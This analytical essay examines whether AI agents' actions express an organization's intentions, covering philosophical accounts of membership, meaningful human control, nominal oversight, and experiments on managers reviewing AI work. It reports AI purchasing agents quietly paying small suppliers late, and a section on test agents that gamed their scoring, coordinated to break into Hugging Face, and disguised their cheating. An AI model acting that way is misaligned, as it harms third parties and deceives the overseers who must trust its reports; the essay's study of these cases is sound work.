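However, a firm's ethos includes more than one number. The manufacturer has also promised to pay by certain dates, and it presumably wants its suppliers to stay in business. A buyer who accepted all of this as a reason would have noticed the conflict and told someone. The agents kept a promise only when the supplier was big enough to retaliate. This counts against them, but a ruthless human buyer might have done the same, and nobody would conclude that he had never belonged to the firm. It seems more accurate to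 say that he was a member who wasn't acting as one on this occasion.

In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025), Seumas Miller denies that existing machines can accept ends. Two robots could lift a piano onto a truck, each adjusting to the other, and could do such work regularly enough to fill a simple organizational role. But their programmers would have given them the function of putting the piano there. Institutional roles such as doctor or police officer also carry moral rights and duties. Miller thinks robots can't recognize these, and he concludes that they are instruments.

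Miller argues in part that people in institutions have to keep working out what a vague end requires. "Winning the war" meant something different by August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many politicians, officers and scientists had helped to give it that meaning. In his view, robots can take part in this process only as instruments. But the purchasing agents did something similar on a small scale. The board's order didn't say how much the survival of small suppliers mattered, and the agents gave it no weight. Miller could reply that they filled the gap without seeing that it mattered morally. That would be fair, but his case would then depend on moral judgment, since software can evidently affect what an organization's ends mean in practice.

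### A hybrid system as one agent

*Philosophies*, an academic journal, published an argument in September 2025 that starts from the whole organization instead of its participants. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) maintains that people and machines together can be a genuine collective agent, without any shared consciousness, if they meet three criteria:

- **Goal alignment:** the people and the AI pursue unified goals, and the AI reliably acts in keeping with human values.
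- **Functional complementarity:** each side contributes abilities that the other lacks, so that together they can do what neither could do alone.
- **Stable interactivity:** they keep adjusting to each other over time and recover from errors.

The article describes a hypothetical case in which drones and human operators have to choose between evacuating people from a flood and dealing with a fire. The AI departs from its protocol to put evacuation first, the operators contribute moral judgment, and the article attributes the decision to the system as a whole. A collective agent requires what the article calls strong equivalence, in which continuous feedback in both directions joins human and AI processing into a single system. Weak equivalence, in which the human and the AI work in parallel and match a human team's results, is not enough.

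One objection the article considers is "cognitive bloat". If anything that contributes to a person's thinking is part of the thinker, then the mind of a scholar who uses Google and Wikipedia to write a paper temporarily includes Google's servers, which is absurd. The philosopher Robert Rupert raised a similar problem using the example of a phone book. He also pointed out that notebooks lack ordinary features of memory, such as old memories interfering with new ones. The article answers that AI systems, unlike notebooks, change with use, and that a component belongs to the agent only if it is deeply embedded in the system's processing and indispensable to it.

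This excludes Google, since the scholar could use another search engine, but the standard still gives odd results. The manufacturer's stock database would seem to qualify, because the firm couldn't fill an order without it, and it changes with every delivery and affects what the firm buys next. The ten human buyers would be excluded because the firm turned out not to need them. A note in the article requires a component to help construct meaning within shared norms, which would exclude the database. But the article also holds that language models have no understanding or purposes of their own, so it is hard to see how they could meet the requirement either.

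The other objection comes from philosophers who think cooperation depends on lived experience. They argue that an AI system can calculate a criminal's risk of reoffending but can't understand his remorse through feeling, so it remains the judge's tool. The article argues that judges also have to infer remorse, often with some bias, and that people can act together without sharing experiences. For example, a radiologist learns when to trust software that detects tumours, and the software improves with feedback.

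The reply is convincing about shared experience, because employees of a large firm who have never met have little experience in common. It is less convincing about moral judgment, which the article leaves to the people in the system. The radiologist is also a doubtful example, since the article elsewhere uses diagnostic AI as an example of something that lacks strong equivalence.

The purchasing office does badly by these criteria. Once the last buyer had left, the agents mostly adjusted to one another, and no person contributed moral judgment to their choices. The late payments also make it doubtful that their goals matched the firm's. An office in which five buyers and five agents corrected one another every day would do much better. Even so, the agents might be parts of the office only as a cell is part of a body. To be members, they would have to contribute judgments of their own.

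### People in the right places

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, David Storrs-Fox assumes that some groups will have AI agents as members and asks when such a group is culpable. He begins with a human organization, Britain's National Health Service, which gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite knowing the risk. The state then covered this up. Many people deserve some blame, but each person's share may be small because they contributed little, worked under pressure or didn't fully understand what was happening. Storrs-Fox thinks that perhaps only the group, the British state, is fully culpable for a harm of that size.

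Culpability requires some grasp of moral matters, which is why a dog that dirties the carpet isn't guilty. A company like Boeing can have this grasp through its employees, just as it builds planes through them. It can also act on it, for example by hiring more experienced safety inspectors. Storrs-Fox starts from the common view that current AI systems lack this grasp. He argues that Boeing wouldn't automatically lose its moral grasp if it gave many of its jobs to AI systems, because the remaining employees could still provide it.

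Storrs-Fox also holds that an agent is culpable for an action only if it could have applied its understanding of right and wrong to that particular action. A mixed group can do this only if people play an appropriate part in what it does. Many of the manufacturer's employees know that it is wrong to leave a small supplier short of cash, but if none of them is involved in the payment schedule, the firm isn't culpable for paying late. It would be culpable if every overdue payment had to go through a person who could release it.

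Storrs-Fox leaves open which roles people have to fill, so it isn't clear how his condition applies to an accounts clerk who sees the invoices getting older but can only send an email about them. His condition also seems to give firms a reason to move people away from unpleasant decisions. A firm that did so might still be culpable for moving them, since people decided to do it.

Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, argues that having states that work like beliefs and goals can't be enough to make something blameworthy, because complex machines have them and aren't blameworthy. Blame is partly meant to make its target feel remorse, which requires sentience, and Collins thinks groups get something like this sentience from their members. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) is more sceptical, arguing that hybrid agents can't be morally responsible.

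Storrs-Fox also considers a simpler proposal, to treat the people in a mixed group as a group agent and blame that agent. He replies that the people may not form a group agent, and compares them to a company's left-handed employees. The left-handers probably aren't a group agent, because they coordinate only as part of the whole workforce and have no goals or actions as left-handers. If AI agents took over all the right-handers' jobs, the left-handers would still lack coordination of their own, so they still wouldn't be a group agent. If the people in a mixed organization are in the same position, the mixed group may be the only group to blame.

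The argument works against the assumption that any people who remain must form a group. It has less force at the manufacturer, where the directors meet, vote and keep minutes. The board could well be a group agent in its own right. Suppliers can blame it for setting the target and leaving the agents unsupervised, but not for choosing late payment, because it didn't make that choice.

The argument also doesn't show that AI agents are members. Air traffic controllers coordinate through radar and radio and could do very little together without them, but neither is a controller. The right-handed employees were members from the start, but the dispute is about whether the software that replaced them is a member too.

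Storrs-Fox's condition concerns culpability, and an action can be intentional without being culpable. For example, a dog that steals a sausage intends to eat it but isn't culpable for the theft. If Storrs-Fox is right, a mixed human-AI firm could intentionally pay its suppliers late without being culpable, because no one involved in the decision understood why paying late was wrong.

### The spreadsheet

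Before the manufacturer had AI agents, its buyers used a spreadsheet to rank suppliers by price. The spreadsheet filled a function, and its rankings affected where orders went, but calling it a member of the purchasing team would not have changed what it did. Someone who regards the agents as instruments can say the same about them. Whatever anyone calls them, they have the same instructions and permissions, and the gasket maker waits 60 days. At most, the label affects how people treat the agents.

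Pursuing goals isn't enough to make an AI agent a member, even though it sets the agent apart from the spreadsheet. Köhler (2020) explains why in *Instrumental Robots*. He grants that an AI system can be an agent of a minimal kind. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, represents the position on the board, aims to win and chooses its moves accordingly. The philosopher Sven Nyholm had argued that when a system pursues a goal under the supervision of someone who can stop it, the two are collaborating. Köhler replies that people use animals as instruments, though animals are also agents under supervision. A falconer's hawk, for example, decides when to dive but doesn't share a plan with the falconer.

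Defenders of membership can accept all this and still object to the comparison with the spreadsheet. Calling the agents members may not change them, but the label can still mark a real difference. The spreadsheet's ranking led to an order only when a buyer acted on it, whereas the agents' choices take effect without anyone adopting them. If the agents are instruments, the firm may have bought ten thousand bolts without anybody deciding to buy them. Those who call the agents instruments can reply that the firm decided in advance, when it set up the office to buy whatever it needed. That is plausible for the bolts, since buying them was the office's purpose, but much less plausible for late payment, which nobody had considered.

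### When membership changes the answer

Whether the late payments express the firm's intention depends on the agents' status in some circumstances but not in others.

| What happened | If the agents are members | If the agents are instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy let buyers use payment dates to save money, and no person knew about the late payments | The firm intended to pay late | The firm intended the saving but not the late payments |
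| Policy required payment on time, and no person knew about the late payments | The agents intended to pay late, against the firm's policy | The firm's software did something that the firm did not intend |
| The head of purchasing read the payment report and left the schedule alone | The head adopted late payment as a means | The head adopted late payment as a means |

The disagreement matters most in the first case. If a human buyer had paid late under such a policy, the decision would have been the firm's, even if no manager ever heard about it. If the AI agents have taken the buyer's place as members, the firm can't claim that it never meant to pay late. If they are instruments, it can truthfully claim that until somebody notices and leaves the schedule alone, or another department starts planning around the delay. The firm might therefore apologize to the gasket maker either for deciding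 to keep her waiting or for failing to check its software.

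## When human direction is real and when it is nominal

The head of purchasing still has formal authority over the manufacturer's AI agents and could order them to pay the gasket maker tomorrow. But the head didn't know about the late payments for months, so this authority did nothing to prevent them. A nominal participant is someone with formal authority whose judgment makes little or no difference to what the organization does. The more nominal participants a firm has, the harder it is to argue that its actions express their intentions. Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons have worked on a similar problem. Many governments want people to stay in control of lethal force, but putting a soldier beside the firing button doesn't guarantee this.

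### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control. The person may only press a button when a light goes on, or may know too little about the machine to judge what it is doing. The paper's account of what is missing starts from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions.

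On that theory, responsibility requires guidance control, which has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, which means that across a fair range of circumstances it leads the person to recognize strong reasons for acting otherwise and to act on them. Someone with agoraphobia, for example, may see an excellent reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but still be unable to go. Second, the process must be the person's own, meaning that the person has taken responsibility for it. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result.

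Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they turn the two parts of guidance control into two conditions on the whole system. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief tracks the truth only if the person would not hold it if it were false. Similarly, a system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different.

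Good results are therefore not enough. In one of their examples, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and got them all right, but it was looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An auditor who checked only the manufacturer's payments to large suppliers could make a similar mistake. Those payments all went out on time, but the agents were responding to the penalties that large suppliers charge, and the promise in the contract had no effect on them.

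The tracing condition requires that an outcome trace back to at least one person who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may cause. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for the outcome. They need not be present when it occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink before driving. A board that meets once a month can therefore satisfy the condition.

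Neither condition requires the people in control to be good. If a commander wants an unlawful attack and so knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the attack as under her control. A board that knew about the late payments and wanted them would likewise be in control of its purchasing office.

The conditions carry over to organizations fairly easily, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already apply them to people, rules and surroundings as well as to the device. But an organization usually has more people who disagree with one another, and more who understand only part of what is going on.

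### When board, manager and client disagree

Suppose the board wants the 8% saving, while the head of purchasing wants to keep the small suppliers in business because two of them make parts no one else sells. The firm's largest customer has asked it to pay its suppliers promptly. No payment schedule can respond fully to all three, and the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant.

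Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to make the condition more usable by ordering reasons from nearest to most distant. Veluwenkamp (2022) describes their scale with a car that steers right. The nearest reason is the driver's intention to leave the motorway, followed by her plan to go home, her wish to get to bed early, and her aim of doing well at work. The reasons of planners and of society, in the form of laws and norms, are more distant still. A designer could have the system follow the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells their example of Lucy, who is driving her automated car by hand and doesn't slow down for an obstruction. The car takes over because her wish to drive conflicts with the more distant aim of arriving safely.

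In the purchasing office, the head's order to pay the gasket maker today would be a near reason and the board's target a more distant one. Under this rule, the agents would refuse the order if it endangered the target, unless a law on payment dates, which is even more distant, overrode both. That may be the wrong result. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as an illustration and accept that reasonable people can disagree about which reasons a system should follow. In a firm, formal authority partly settles this, because the head works for the board and the customer can insist only on what its contract provides. The contracts with the small suppliers also limit the board.

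Even after everyone agrees whose reasons count, those reasons may not settle what to do. Kozlovski borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. A system that gave every reason a number could always calculate an answer, but only by inventing a unit of measurement. If the last part of the saving and the survival of a small supplier compare in this way, the agents could respond to every reason the directors have and still have a choice to make. What they chose would then depend partly on the agents themselves and their designers.

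Veluwenkamp raises a different objection, that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what someone takes to count in favour of an action, and a normative reason is what actually counts in favour of it. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to be about normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory is. A drug addict has plenty of motives but lacks control because she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop.

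This creates a problem for assigning responsibility. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a good reason is a reason for everybody. The fact that a payment would save a small firm from bankruptcy would then be as much the software designer's reason as the manager's, so finding that a system responds to it couldn't show which of them is in control. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking only to establish whether the system responds to the right things, and to use tracing to establish who is responsible.

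That seems a sensible division for designers who want safe machines, but motivating reasons matter more in determining whose intention an action expresses. Suppose the directors wanted to pay late, but the agents paid on time because late payment is unfair. The agents would be responding to a good reason, but the payments would not express the directors' intention. When people direct an organization badly, its actions express their mistakes.

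### When no one understands the whole

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for how they use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The tracing condition requires at least one person to both understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use, so it fails here even though the group collectively does both.

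Something similar could easily happen at the manufacturer. The technician who set up the agents' accounts knows that they can move payment dates, but considers payment policy the head of purchasing's job. The head accepts responsibility for purchasing but thinks that the agents only negotiate prices. A clerk in accounts has noticed the unpaid invoices and assumes that somebody agreed to them. None of the three knows enough to see that the agents are meeting the board's target by paying small suppliers late. A meeting may be enough to fix this, because if the head learned there what the other two know, the condition would be met from then on.

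Human direction can be real even if no one understands the whole system. An airline pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and on an automatic system that steers the plane away from other aircraft. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the pilot should check beforehand whether this equipment will let him do what he ought to do. A later accident can trace back to him if he could have checked and didn't, but it traces back to the designers if they made checking impossible.

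Kozlovski notes that the condition is deliberately vague about how much understanding is enough, so that it can fit different settings. Understanding could mean knowing how a system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner workings. For the late payments, the head of purchasing would not need to know how a language model works. It would be enough to know that the agents set payment dates, that they would keep looking for savings when prices fell short, and that the firm counted saved interest as a saving.

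### A test of nominal participation

A simple test of whether someone's part in an organization is nominal is whether the organization would have acted differently if that person had judged differently. The test has the same form as tracking, but it applies to one person rather than the whole system.

If the manufacturer's three directors vote unanimously for the 8% target, no single director's vote changes the result, but that doesn't make their direction nominal. The test therefore has to cover a range of decisions, including close ones.

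The other adjustment comes from a case that Kozlovski takes from earlier work on explainable AI. Herbert, a human resources executive, has the final say on hiring. He rejects a candidate, April, on the recommendation of accredited software, and he has no way of knowing that the software is biased against Black women. April would have stayed in the running if Herbert had judged differently, so he passes the simple test. But he had no basis for judging differently, and Kozlovski concludes that he was in effect a messenger for the software. A person's participation is real only if the organization follows their judgment and they are able to reach a different judgment when there is reason to. Herbert fails the second condition, and a deputy who studies every contract carefully but whose vetoes the board always overturns fails the first.

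Suppose the manufacturer reacts to the late payments by making one person approve everything the purchasing agents propose. She sees 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If she had time to study them, she would reject 20, or 5%, as errors. She catches 40% of these errors and never rejects a sound decision, so she changes eight decisions, or 2% of the total. The other 392 would have been the same if she had signed everything unread, and 12 of those are errors.

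Changing 2% of decisions does not show that she is a nominal participant, because she would also change that few if the agents served her very well. The table compares three approvers who each change eight of 400 decisions.

| Agents' errors | Errors caught | Decisions changed | Errors that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 (100%) | 2% | 0 |
| 20 | 8 (40%) | 2% | 12 |
| 200 | 8 (4%) | 2% | 192 |

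The approver in the top row has real control. She changes little because there is little she would want to change, and she would probably have caught many of the agents' mistakes if they had made more. The control of the approver in the bottom row is close to nominal, since half of what goes out under her name is contrary to her aims. So the share of decisions a person changes means very little unless we know how many they should have changed. One way to find out is to slip known errors into the day's work, as experiments on human reviewers do.

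She may even change fewer decisions as her influence grows. If she rejects every late payment for a week and the agents stop proposing them, she will have fewer decisions to change the next week because her judgment has already changed what the agents propose. It therefore helps to ask what would happen if she changed her mind about a policy. If she decided on Monday that small suppliers must be paid on time, and Tuesday's 400 decisions reflected this, she would be directing the office. If they did not, and she had to pick out the late payments one at a time, her judgment would affect only the payments she noticed.

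At 72 seconds each, that might not be far. One payment dated 60 days after the due date may look like a typing error or a special arrangement. The policy becomes visible only when someone sorts the payments by supplier size, and an approver who takes decisions one by one never sees them sorted. She could do better by giving six minutes to each of the 40 most important decisions, which would take four hours and leave 40 seconds for each of the rest. But she would then depend on the agents, or whoever ranks the decisions, to tell her which 40 those are.

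### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents were trying to do. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

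OpenAI's researchers wanted to measure how well their models could attack practice targets. Each agent was supposed to get into its own target through one specified weakness. The instructions said that no other way would count, and the agents were meant to work in isolation. But the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible, because the specified weakness did not let anyone in. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

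The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The first reports gave a different motive, with OpenAI saying that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack, allowing several reasons per agent.

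| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Access that all the agents could use | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting their target reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI system had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring for about 60% of them and solutions or records for about 30%. These labels are rough, and METR did not check them in detail. METR also warns that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of its analysis, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol. Kozlovski also cites a warning that a model's written reasoning can sound convincing without reflecting how it reached its decision.

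Even so, the tracking condition plainly failed. The researchers wanted a measurement, and a score obtained by cheating would have been useless for that purpose. The agents pursued the score anyway, much as the image software relied on snow. They did respond to the rule about the specified weakness, but in the wrong way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers they needed, and they then spent days trying to make it look as if they had got them legitimately. They did this to satisfy a check that they wrongly believed was part of the scoring.

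Misunderstanding can't explain most of this. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's computers. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the agents could recognize the reason against what they were doing but rarely acted on it.

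The agents responded to one another much more readily. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had at some point taken on work from it, directly or through others. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the rest. The agents also set up rules for owning a piece of work and vetoing a risky step, but these rules did not always have much effect. One agent announced a high-stakes step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did, so their veto was also nominal by the test of nominal participation.

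METR could not determine why the agents cooperated so willingly. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents' training had included working with other agents, so they may have treated messages on the board as proper instructions. If so, OpenAI had influenced the agents' behavior without intending what they did together, just as the provider of the purchasing agents had influenced the late payments.

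It is hard to attribute the intention behind the attack to anyone but the agents. They pursued an aim for days, looked for other means when one failed, and passed unfinished work to successors. This behavior fits much of the role Bratman gives to intention. The late payments at least served the board's target, whereas the attack defeated the purpose of OpenAI's test.

Tracing is less clear. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Its staff therefore failed the test of nominal participation during the attack, although they had the authority to shut down every agent involved. But people at OpenAI had earlier chosen the test, launched tens of thousands of agents and turned off a filter on GPT-5.6 Sol that METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.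 OpenAI says the model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release.

OpenAI had also had a warning on 4 July, when heavy use by agents brought down an internal service. The investigation that followed dealt with a flaw that had let agents take control of the service. OpenAI paused some of its tests, wiped the service, including the messages agents had been leaving there, and approved a restart on 7 July. Whoever approved the restart could probably have understood that the agents might get out of bounds again. It is less clear whether that person could have foreseen hundreds of agents attacking another company, which is close to what California alleges in its suit against OpenAI. METR's investigation can't settle that question, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

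If the break-in traces back to the people who restarted the tests, they are responsible for it in the way a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. The driver chose to drink and may have known the danger, but did not intend to hit anyone.

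## Experiments on people who approve AI agents' work

A manager who approves an AI agent's work without noticing one of its choices has authorized that choice but doesn't intend it. Experiments can measure how much approvers notice, and whether that depends on what their firm calls the software. The most direct test is *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which gave managers documents with planted errors.

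### Reviewing the work of ALEX-3

The researchers began by surveying 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their organization lists AI agents on its organization or workflow charts, and 31% said its leaders present AI as a teammate or employee. The practice was more common in large companies. The sample came from a commercial network of experts, so the percentages describe the respondents, not firms in general.

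About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, which were job descriptions for the HR managers and budgets for the finance managers. Everyone in a field got the same drafts with the same errors. One group read that they had written the drafts themselves using an AI tool. Another read that the drafts were by ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's chart. The rest read that the drafts were by Alex, a human employee in the same position.

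Wiles and colleagues scored accuracy with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors. If there are 20 errors to find and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, the manager scores 0.47 out of 1. The managers also chose whether to ask for a second reviewer and divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organization's leaders and the AI system.

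Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool did not significantly change any of the main outcomes. The margin of error makes an average fall in accuracy of more than about four points unlikely. However, about a quarter of the managers in the tool and human groups could not correctly say afterwards who had written the drafts, which would weaken any effect of the label.

The researchers then separated the managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organization charts from the rest. The table shows the effect of labeling the AI an employee rather than a tool, in percentage points, except for accuracy, which is in hundredths of the F1 score.

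| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on the firm's charts | AI agents on the firm's charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | +2 | −7 |
| Asked for a second reviewer | +3 | −3 | +22 |
| Accountability given to oneself | −2 | +1 | −9 |
| Accountability given to the AI | +3 | +2 | +8 |

In firms with AI agents on their organization charts, accuracy fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, and requests for a second reviewer rose from 50% to 72%. The managers' share of the accountability fell from 51 points to about 42, while the AI's rose from 19 to about 27.

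Some published summaries omit that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. BCG, which employs three of the researchers, gives a figure of 18% fewer errors in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) without mentioning this limit, and Fortune (2026) also describes the effect as if it held for managers generally. The 18% may refer to the relative drop in the share of planted errors found, which fell seven points from 37%, or about 19%, in the March 2026 version of the paper. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the July version gives about 16% and still limits the finding to firms with AI agents on their organization charts.

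### How far to trust the subgroup

If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, it had only about 187 people, or roughly 60 per label. Some of them had no accuracy score, since 100 managers in the full sample submitted no reviewed documents. The statistical evidence for a difference between the two kinds of firm is strong for second reviews (p < 0.01) and moderate for accuracy (p < 0.05). For accountability, the difference is significant only at the 10% level, a threshold many researchers would not accept.

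It is also unclear whether the researchers planned to look at this subgroup. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), listed the outcomes in advance but did not mention organization charts. The full analysis plan, which isn't public, may have included them. When researchers can divide a sample in many ways, some division will often show a difference by chance.

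Even if the difference is real, listing AI agents on the charts may not have caused it. The researchers randomized the label each manager saw, but the firms had decided whether to list AI agents. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in technology or firm size could explain the pattern, and none reproduced it. They report no such check for seniority, although 43% of managers in firms with AI agents on their charts held the most junior of the three ranks, compared with 30% in other firms.

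The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Finance managers read either that they had only recently started using the tool or that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. They might reasonably check a colleague of six months less closely than new software, regardless of the label. The subgroup result is therefore weak support for the claim that giving software a job title makes managers careless, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment in firms that list AI agents, with more closely matched descriptions.

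The managers' overall performance deserves more attention than it has received. When the documents carried the AI-tool label, managers found on average only 41% of the errors. In the subgroup, a typical manager would have caught about seven of 20 errors in the tool's work and six in ALEX-3's, and approved the other 13 or 14. The time limit probably reduced how many they caught, but many managers who approve AI agents' work are also short of time.

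### Passing the buck, or knowing one's limits

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described the managers' behaviour to Fortune as "passing the buck". Wiles similarly suspects that managers regard an AI employee's mistakes as a problem for the technical team or for the executives who wanted AI employees, according to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026). Managers talked this way in interviews. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that at one organization with an agent named Kevin, people ask why Kevin made a mistake when there is an error.

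But the experiment rewarded some requests for a second reviewer. Managers gained three reward tickets if they asked for one after finding fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they asked after finding more than half. Since they usually found fewer than half, asking was usually the right choice. In the subgroup, the AI-employee label led managers to find fewer errors but made them about 17 percentage points more likely to choose correctly whether to ask. A head of purchasing who can't make sense of a payment schedule and sends it to the treasury oversees the agents better than one who just signs it, provided that the treasury doesn't assume the head has already checked it.

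Managers might also check less simply because checking takes effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who weighs that effort against its benefits, while the employer judges only the results. In the model, very small differences in how well people can verify an AI's output lead to sharply different behaviour. Some workers delegate too much and check too little, even though they are neither biased nor confused about who is responsible. If managers behave the same way, telling them that they answer for the agent's work would help only if it changed the consequences they face for missing an error.

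### When the human gets more of the blame

Another set of experiments seems to contradict the shift in accountability. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies to imagine a bank team that processes loan applications, made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. Participants then read that the bank had traced a failure, such as discriminatory lending, to the team. They did not learn which member had caused it, and they divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

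The person got 7 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI system than when it was another human. This happened whether participants imagined themselves in the team or judged somebody else, and for both a minor filing error and falsified financial records. In the study that tested for a cause, beliefs about autonomy accounted for about 44% of the effect. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act, so they saw the human as the one who could have acted differently. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister these studies, but the effect appeared in all four.

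Once the comparisons match, the two sets of results conflict only in the subgroup of firms with AI agents on their charts. Wiles and colleagues' nine-point fall compares an AI employee with an AI tool, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI partner with a human one. Wiles and colleagues' data also allow a comparison with a human. Their main comparison assumes that the human label has the same effect in both kinds of firm. On that assumption, managers in firms without AI agents on their charts took about four points more accountability for ALEX-3's drafts than for Alex's. Nyilasy and colleagues would predict an increase, but this one is small enough to be chance. In firms with AI agents on their charts, managers took about six points less. Without the assumption, the differences grow to about seven points more and 15 points less. The gap in the subgroup may therefore be as large as the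 biggest one Nyilasy and colleagues found, but in the opposite direction.

The studies also measured blame differently. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants could divide responsibility only between the two team members, so any they took off the AI had to go to the person. Wiles and colleagues' managers could also assign it to their team or to the organization's leaders. In Nyilasy and colleagues' first study, participants paired with an AI took more of the blame than those paired with a human, but still less than half of it, assigning 48 points to themselves and 52 to the AI.

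Participants also had different roles. The person in the bank scenario worked alongside the AI, while the managers supervised ALEX-3. Participants in the bank scenario knew that the team had done harm, but nobody had told the managers of any harm when they divided accountability. A supervisor can attribute a mistake to a subordinate more easily than someone who made the decision jointly can.

The remaining disagreement might be due to how independent the AI seems. An agent with a job title and six months in the post may look freer to act than an AI system paired with a loan officer. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides some support for this. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated how much the system and its user were to blame, each out of 100.

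| What the user told the AI system to do | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money | 50 | 74 |
| Neither; the AI chose the goal and the means | 49 | 73 |

Most of the blame moved to the AI once it chose the means, and letting it also choose the goal made almost no difference. The middle case is close to that of the purchasing office, where the board asked for savings and the agents thought of paying late. Hacking is a serious crime, though, and people might blame software less for a late payment. Wiles and colleagues did not measure how independent ALEX-3 seemed to managers, so nobody has yet tested whether perceived independence explains their subgroup result.

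These ratings cannot establish whose intention an action expresses. Even if everyone at the manufacturer blamed the agents, an email from the head of purchasing approving the delay would still show that the head intended it.

### Teams of agents and a safety lead

Responsibility can also get lost among the AI agents themselves. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues' *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines why teams of AI agents can behave worse than single agents. It shares several authors with Shen and colleagues' earlier study of AI teams. In its main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

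Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. No program could treat every sepsis patient and stay within budget, so the researchers could see which goal the agents gave up. They compared one agent doing the whole job with a team of agents, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1.

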